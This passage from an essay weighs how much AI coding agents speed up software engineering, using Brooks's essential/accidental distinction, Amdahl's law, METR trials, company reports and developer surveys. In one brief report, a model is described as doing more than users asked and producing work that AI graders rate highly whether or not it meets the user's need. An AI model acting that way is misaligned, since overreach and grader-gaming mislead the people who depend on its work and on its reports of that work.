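2. The big gains of the past came from removing accidental difficulty. High-level programming languages, for example, spared programmers the details of the machine, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.
3. A tool that removes only accidental difficulty can save no more than the time people spend on it.
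4. People now spend most of their time on the essential part.
5. So no single tool will make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

The third step is to calculate the speedup from removing accidental work. If accidental work takes a share *a* of the total time, removing all of it makes the whole job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The job goes twice as fast if *a* is a half, and ten times as fast only if *a* is nine-tenths.

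Brooks offered the fourth step as a belief, and it is hard to check. *Today Was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) collected almost 6,000 responses from developers at Microsoft, who estimated that coding took only about 15% of their working day. Meetings and fixing bugs each took about as much. But these categories don't separate essential from accidental work. Programmers make many small decisions about what the software should do while writing it, which is essential work, and a meeting about a broken build tool is accidental work. So the survey suggests that writing code was a small part of the job before coding agents existed, at least at Microsoft, but it didn't measure how much of the rest was essential.

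Brooks gives four reasons for thinking that the essential part will stay hard, and two of them matter especially for models. The first is that software has to fit in with laws, institutions and other systems. Different people designed these at different times, often with no deep reason for their choices, so nobody can work out the rules by thinking harder. The second is that the rules keep changing, partly because people who like a program find new uses for it. The other two reasons are that software is extremely complex and that nobody can draw a good picture of it. These may be smaller obstacles for a model than for a person, since a model can read a lot of code in minutes and may not need the picture.

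Brooks didn't expect artificial intelligence to change much, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." The most advanced systems of the time followed rules that programmers had extracted from human experts, and Brooks thought they could give useful advice on things like testing.

Brooks's comments on program verification suggest a limit to how much of this harder work a model can do by reviewing its own code. Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and much of the work is finding faults in the specification. Likewise, revising code until it passes the tests doesn't show that the specification is right. Careful rereading can still find some of those faults. If one requirement lets guests pay without an account and another makes an account number mandatory for every order, a model can notice the contradiction, but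 it can't tell from the text which requirement the client would rather give up.

Coding agents may also help with the essential part indirectly. Brooks argues that clients don't know what they want, and that nobody can specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommends quick prototypes. If an agent builds three versions of a payment page in an afternoon, the client can find out what they want by trying them. Faster implementation then saves more time than implementation used to take, which the third step doesn't account for.

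The argument is also about tools that only help people express their decisions. It doesn't apply to a model that can make good decisions itself, and only experiments can show whether a model can do that.

### "Make checkout faster"

Here is a made-up request. The manager of an online shop asks an agent to "make checkout faster". The agent times each step and finds that a fraud check keeps customers waiting for two seconds before the shop confirms their order. It moves the check to after the confirmation. The tests pass, and checkout is two seconds faster. Plenty could still be wrong:

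| Stage | Possible mistake | Could self-review find it? | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people want | Customers minded typing their address twice, not waiting two seconds | It could only notice that "faster" is vague | What customers told the support team |
| Choosing a design | The shop now confirms some orders and cancels them later | Yes, but not whether that is acceptable | How many cancellations the manager would accept |
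| Implementation | If the fraud check crashes, a fraudulent order stays confirmed | Yes | None |
| Review | The change has no off switch, which the team always adds to payment code | Only if someone wrote the rule down | An unwritten habit |
| Integration | The warehouse sends out goods as soon as the shop confirms an order | Only if the agent can read the warehouse's code | How another team's system works |
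| Operation | On a busy day, unfinished fraud checks pile up | Partly, with simulated traffic | How customers behave during a sale |
| Maintenance | Next year, the payment provider demands that the check come first | No | A rule that doesn't exist yet |

An agent needs information from outside the code for every mistake except the crash. For most of the others, the missing fact exists, and the agent might find it by reading support messages, searching the warehouse's code or asking the manager. So a lot depends on whether the agent has access to the right records and knows when to ask. A new employee would also lack most of these facts, but would learn many of them from colleagues in the first few months.

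Self-review could even do some harm here. The agent took "faster" to mean a shorter wait, so it would check its work against that reading. It would accurately report that checkout is two seconds faster, and the manager might conclude that the problem is solved.

### Work where the facts are on record

Agents now do a lot of work that people used to consider the human part of engineering. For example, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows and installer.

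To build the prototype operating system, the model had to choose an architecture, divide up the work and fit the pieces together. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only fill in code once a person has done the design. But an operating system is an unusually convenient test, because textbooks and public code describe what one should do, and it is easy to check whether it starts on a laptop. Nobody depended on the prototype yet, so the agents didn't have to worry about letting down customers or breaking other teams' software. The project tests how well a model handles complexity in Brooks's sense much more than how well it copes with arbitrary rules that keep changing.

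OpenAI has some evidence from a messier setting, its own research infrastructure. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI says its staff find its agents very good at troubleshooting there. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

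Better infrastructure could explain part of the drop. But if the agents did replace the helpers, they were handling problems in systems that only OpenAI has, so they must have needed more than general programming knowledge. They presumably had logs, documentation and the code. The warehouse's behaviour in the checkout example is also specific to one system, and an agent with enough access could find out about it.

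Maintenance is harder, because a poor design decision may cause no trouble until someone needs to change the code again. *SWE-CI* (Jialong Chen, Xander Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tries to capture this by having agents take a project through a series of changes. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which used a release with 226 tasks, describes the procedure:

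1. Each task starts from an old version of a real project. Tests from a later version define what the project should do by the end.
2. The benchmark runs those tests on the current code.
3. An "architect" agent studies the failures and the code, works out what is missing or wrong, and writes requirements.
4. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the tests pass or the rounds run out.

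*SWE-CI* reports that 20 models from eight providers struggled to maintain code quality over many rounds of revision, even with an outside check on their work. They had particular trouble with regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

On a short exercise, good tests keep further edits from spoiling a correct program, because the loop stops as soon as the program passes. In a long project, the loop can't stop until every test passes, and until then each edit may break parts that already work. If 60 tests fail at the start and each round fixes ten, the job takes six rounds. If each round also breaks two tests that used to pass, it takes eight, and if each round breaks ten, it never ends. The tests will reveal the damage, but someone still has to repair it without causing more.

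The results date from March 2026, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The benchmark also makes one part of maintenance easier than it is in practice, because the architect can study failing tests that already reflect the decisions about the next version. In a company, somebody has to make those decisions before anyone can write the tests.

### Working out what somebody wants

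*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) surveys the obstacles to automating software engineering, including work beyond writing new code, such as testing and maintenance. One obstacle is vague specifications. A short request leaves most decisions open, and a model that doesn't ask about them has to guess. But this is a position paper, and it is old for this field, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as evidence about current models.

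Reports on the newest models disagree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It often does more than the user asked for, and it seems very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz saw from other users was also negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the release that the company had more to do to make the models nice to work with.

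Anthropic makes much more optimistic claims for its own models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces the company's advice to developers using Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, which is to pick a job they would expect to take a week, let the model interview them for the specification, and check back in the morning. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic employee who created Claude Code, called Fable 5 a design partner with judgement and taste that earlier models lacked. These claims come from the company that sells the model, but an interview is still the right remedy for the problem in the first row of the checkout table. If the agent asks the manager what prompted the request, it may learn about the addresses before it changes the fraud check.

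*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, describes what Fable 5.2 did with some very open requests. One was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model studied the keyboard's software to learn how the lights and the knob worked, then wrote six games that ran on the first try. Another request was to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they go out to bid. The model read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues.

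These results are impressive, and the requests were vague. But the blogger would have been happy with many different games, while the shop's manager had one particular problem. The keyboard therefore tested whether the model could invent something, and is only weak evidence of whether it can find out what somebody has in mind. The business is a harder test, because the idea is good only if salespeople pay for the newsletter.

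These accounts are all anecdotes, and they could differ because of the models, the users or the kinds of request. They agree that when the weakness appears, the model is capable of the work but does the wrong task.

### Deciding what is worth doing

OpenAI's September report also has figures on how its researchers divide their work with agents. OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases:

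- Decide what to work on and what to continue.
- Design the research and write engineering specifications.
- Build the code and the datasets.
- Run the training and the tests.
- Analyse the results.
- Communicate the findings and decisions.

Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agents' output in January 2026. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of their output.

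OpenAI's rare use of agents for planning is evidence of who plans there, but very little evidence of whether agents could plan. OpenAI counted tokens, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. If an agent writes a 2,000-token plan and then two million tokens of code, planning makes up only 0.1% of its output, even if the agent made every important decision. Researchers may also keep the big decisions because they want to, or because the company wants people in charge of them. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

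OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher. The difference between the two is roughly the part of the job that Brooks called essential.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates for August to October 2026: agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The infrastructure figure should have been the highest if implementation were easy for models and everything else were hard. This may be because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. An agent that writes up an experiment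 usually already has the results, and somebody has decided that the experiment was worth running. TechRadar adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work they appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Interviews at OpenAI offer rare, limited evidence on whether judgement is improving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports where researchers there said the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights.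 Another said the main idea was human but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

That is a real change in about two months, though the evidence is a few people's memories of conversations, and it is often hard to tell whose idea something was. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some interviewees said that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

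The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a summary of METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, reports that human researchers remain in control there too, and that models help largely as research assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR has also tested judgement directly, with a task in its November 2026 update that asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, which no program can mark. Designing an evaluation is close to engineering a good test suite, because the designer has to choose something worth measuring, find a task that measures it and think of ways a model could cheat. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

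METR did see progress. A year earlier, it judged models' designs to be "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A model can evidently clear this bar without being useful to METR, whose staff design evaluations for a living and probably have high standards. These two judgments can't show how fast models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. But testing for stagnation in the strict sense requires only a ranking, and the newer models rank higher on this task.

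### Judging finished work

A model that reviews its own work has to recognise good work, and this also seems harder without a test to run. METR had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. Philosophy is very different from engineering, but choosing between two reasonable designs for the checkout page requires similar judgment, because neither contains an error that a program could find.

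A model's preferences shape both its draft and its opinion of the draft, so it will probably approve most of its own errors of judgement, however many times it reviews them. If the agent moved the fraud check because it favours technical fixes, it may well choose that design again when comparing it with a colleague's plan to remove the second address form. A second model isn't necessarily a better judge, if Mowshowitz is right that Astra can score well with AI graders without doing what the user wanted. The manager could learn more by asking a few customers.

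## If models write the code, how much faster does engineering get?

A model that only writes code can still speed up a whole project, but by less than it speeds up the coding. Brooks's calculation was for a tool that removes one kind of work completely. Amdahl's law covers the more usual case, in which a tool makes that work faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put the idea forward in 1967, to show how little extra processors help if part of a program can't use them. If a share s of the total time goes on work that becomes a times as fast, then:

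speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 4 hours and the other work still takes 60. The project then takes 64 hours, which is 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the project could be at most 1.67 times as fast.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
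|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The first row uses roughly the share of the working day that Microsoft's developers said they spent coding in 2019.

### Ways past the limit

The limit holds only if the other 60 hours stay as they are. If agents also halve the time for meetings, design, testing and review, the project takes 34 hours and goes 2.9 times as fast. But if checking unfamiliar code makes that other work take 20% longer, the project takes 76 hours and the speedup falls to 1.3.

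Faster coding can also change what people choose to work on. An engineer who still spends 40% of the week on code, but writes it ten times faster, produces ten times as much of it. That week's output would have taken 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 weeks by hand. It is probably worth less than 4.6 weeks of the earlier work, because much of the extra code will be prototypes and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. The gain in value is therefore between 1.56 and 4.6 times, and two engineers with the same tools could honestly report very different speedups from AI.

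Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. If coding had taken 40% of their time, and only coding got faster, they could finish projects at most 1.67 times as fast. Their output of code would be limited to the same increase if each project needed a fixed amount. So either the other stages sped up too, or engineers now write far more code for each project. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

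METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) examined what eight times as much code implies for research, and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model considered. Others at METR disagree. The conclusion also assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier.

That assumption matters a lot. Suppose output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, so extra code has diminishing returns. Eight times the code then gives 2.3 times the output. If three quarters of the new lines are padding, useful code only doubles and output rises by just 32%.

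### Nineteen percent slower

The best-known experiment on this question found that AI made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR allowed or forbade AI at random for each task. Otherwise, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and the trial could not have separated the effect of the tool from the effect of that choice.

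When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the study, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown may have been small, but a large speedup in this setting is very unlikely.

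Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone can't slow down the whole task, so something else has to take longer, such as explaining the task, waiting for the model or fixing what it wrote. If AI had halved 40 minutes of coding, the other 60 minutes of work would have had to grow to 99 for the total to reach 119. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the model's code. When METR (2025) gave an agent a few of the trial's tasks to do alone, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

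These developers also knew their projects very well, which left the model less to add. A newcomer to the same code might have worked faster with the model. METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even after doing the work, the developers misjudged the model's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, and that finding about people's judgement may hold for longer.

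### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) reported in February that 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, had worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, the developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

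| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with no effect. But the first two intervals barely overlap, so the change from a slowdown to a speedup is probably not just chance.

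METR doesn't trust the size of these numbers, mainly because developers had started to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. In a made-up example, ten tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. With AI, all ten take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves out those three, the experiment will find a saving of only 10%.

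Some developers also abandoned tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the average time without AI would be too low, which would again understate how much time AI saves. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

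METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that the raw results are more likely to understate the speedup than overstate it. That seems right, since the main biases hide gains. But a developer's refusal to work without AI only shows how much that person likes it or expects from it, and the first group liked it even though it was slowing them down.

### What people report and what teams deliver

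Surveys show much larger gains than the experiments do. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. You would expect this gap if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times in March 2027.

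The estimate is for March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the estimate could still be right, but METR itself sees reasons to doubt the size of the answers. METR (2026) was harsher about a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, judging that it provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

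In *The AI efficiency plateau*, DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, tracked reported time savings from AI at more than 500 companies from May 2025 to April 2026. Almost a third of the developers who began by saving less than four hours a week reached the top group, which saved six or more, and most people who reached it did so in under two quarters. But two thirds of those who reached the top group later reported smaller savings. DX suggests that the easy tasks may have run out, that reviews and other teams may have become the bottleneck, or that people may have got used to AI and started comparing each quarter with the last one instead of with the time before AI.

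Another explanation is that the answers vary by chance. Suppose every developer has a 20% chance of reporting high savings in any given quarter, with no trend. Someone who does so in the first of four quarters has three left, so the chance of never repeating it is 0.8^3, or 51%. If they first do so in the third quarter, they have one left, and the chance is 80%. DX found that 50.5% of developers who reached the top group within one quarter never reported such savings again, compared with 79% of those who took two quarters. DX interprets the second figure as a sign that slow, steady adoption doesn't last either, but those developers may have had less time left to repeat their result.

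Real answers can't be quite that random, and DX's groups probably mix people with different numbers of quarters left. Still, a worse quarter will usually follow a developer's best one whether or not the models improve, so these data are poor evidence of a plateau.

Counting finished work avoids relying on how fast people feel they are. DX's earlier research found that AI raised the number of pull requests by 7.8% at the median organisation. Amdahl's law gives a similar figure, 8%, if coding takes 15% of the time and becomes twice as fast, though the match may be a coincidence. Pull requests also vary widely in size, so a team that starts splitting its work into smaller ones will appear more productive.

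Producing more changes can also mean producing more faults. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys teams about throughput (how quickly and how often they release changes) and instability (how often a release goes wrong and needs urgent repair). In 2024, teams that used AI more tended to have lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, they tended to have higher throughput but still more instability. Teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, so the surveys don't show that AI caused these differences. The shift in throughput is consistent with METR's two experiments over about the same period, which found first a slowdown and then a probable speedup.

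CircleCI runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, so it has records of what teams did rather than their opinions. In its 2026 report on software delivery, the typical team was running more builds on feature branches, the separate copies where developers try out changes, but fewer on the main branch, the version that goes to users. This could happen if agents add new code to feature branches faster than people can review and merge it, or if teams merge the same amount of work in larger batches.

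### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Anthropic is close to the best case for AI-assisted engineering, because its staff use models that nobody else has and much of what they build is for themselves. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers had access to employee surveys and to figures on computing power and staffing, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They also interviewed about 15 people.

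METR estimates that capability, measured on Anthropic's own index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations for that drop: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow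 starting period would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

None of this measures how much faster Anthropic's engineers work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

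METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR considers this share very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the guess because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for speeding up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research.

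Outsiders still have to take the 80% largely on trust, although METR took reasonable precautions. It accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. A company that wanted to hide its acceleration would also be unlikely to have invited METR in.

### Researchers or computing power?

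Imas and Garicano's objection, that faster-growing spending may explain much of the increase, now has a more exact version. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power for experiments. Researchers propose ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. If AI produces more ideas and more code, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to try them out. Tadepalli uses this model:

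software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Research labour here includes both human and AI work. If computing power stays fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If labour and computing power grow together, each only has to double. In that case labour accounts for 55% of the growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's own share falls below half, and adds that the result doesn't depend on this equation.

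The model also makes METR's twofold estimate easier to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a claim that an earlier AI model had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff, working without AI, did four hours' work in every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. A 3.5-fold gain is almost as hard to accept, but a twofold gain combined with twice the computing power is much more plausible. Kwa's estimate from the volume of code is also roughly twofold.

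Anthropic could afford the extra computers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the company's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, and notes that more revenue means more money for computing power.

How much of the acceleration to credit to AI rather than to additional computers partly depends on how you count. If Anthropic bought the computers only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI caused that spending too. The distinction matters more for predictions, because an acceleration that needs ever more computers will slow down when money or chips run short. *AI 2027* expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically, and *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this depends on no stage of the work holding back the rest. METR saw no important bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months,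 but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Better models, same delivery date

If coding takes 40% of a project, a model that makes coding ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.56 times as fast. A model that makes coding a hundred times as fast makes the project 1.66 times as fast. The second model speeds up coding ten times as much as the first, but projects finish only 6% sooner, a difference few managers or surveys would detect. So project speed can level off while models keep getting much better at writing code.

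Slow delivery therefore isn't good evidence that models have stagnated. After a tenfold speedup, coding takes only 4 of the remaining 64 hours, so further gains have to come from the other 60. If a company uses agents heavily for years and still delivers only a little faster, the agents aren't taking over much of the non-coding work. That may be because they can't, or because the company doesn't trust them with it, hasn't given them access to the right records, or requires a person to approve every change.

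The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer large economic gains from benchmarks. A company can't predict from longer time horizons how long its staff will spend agreeing on the specification, or how long the finished code will wait for review.
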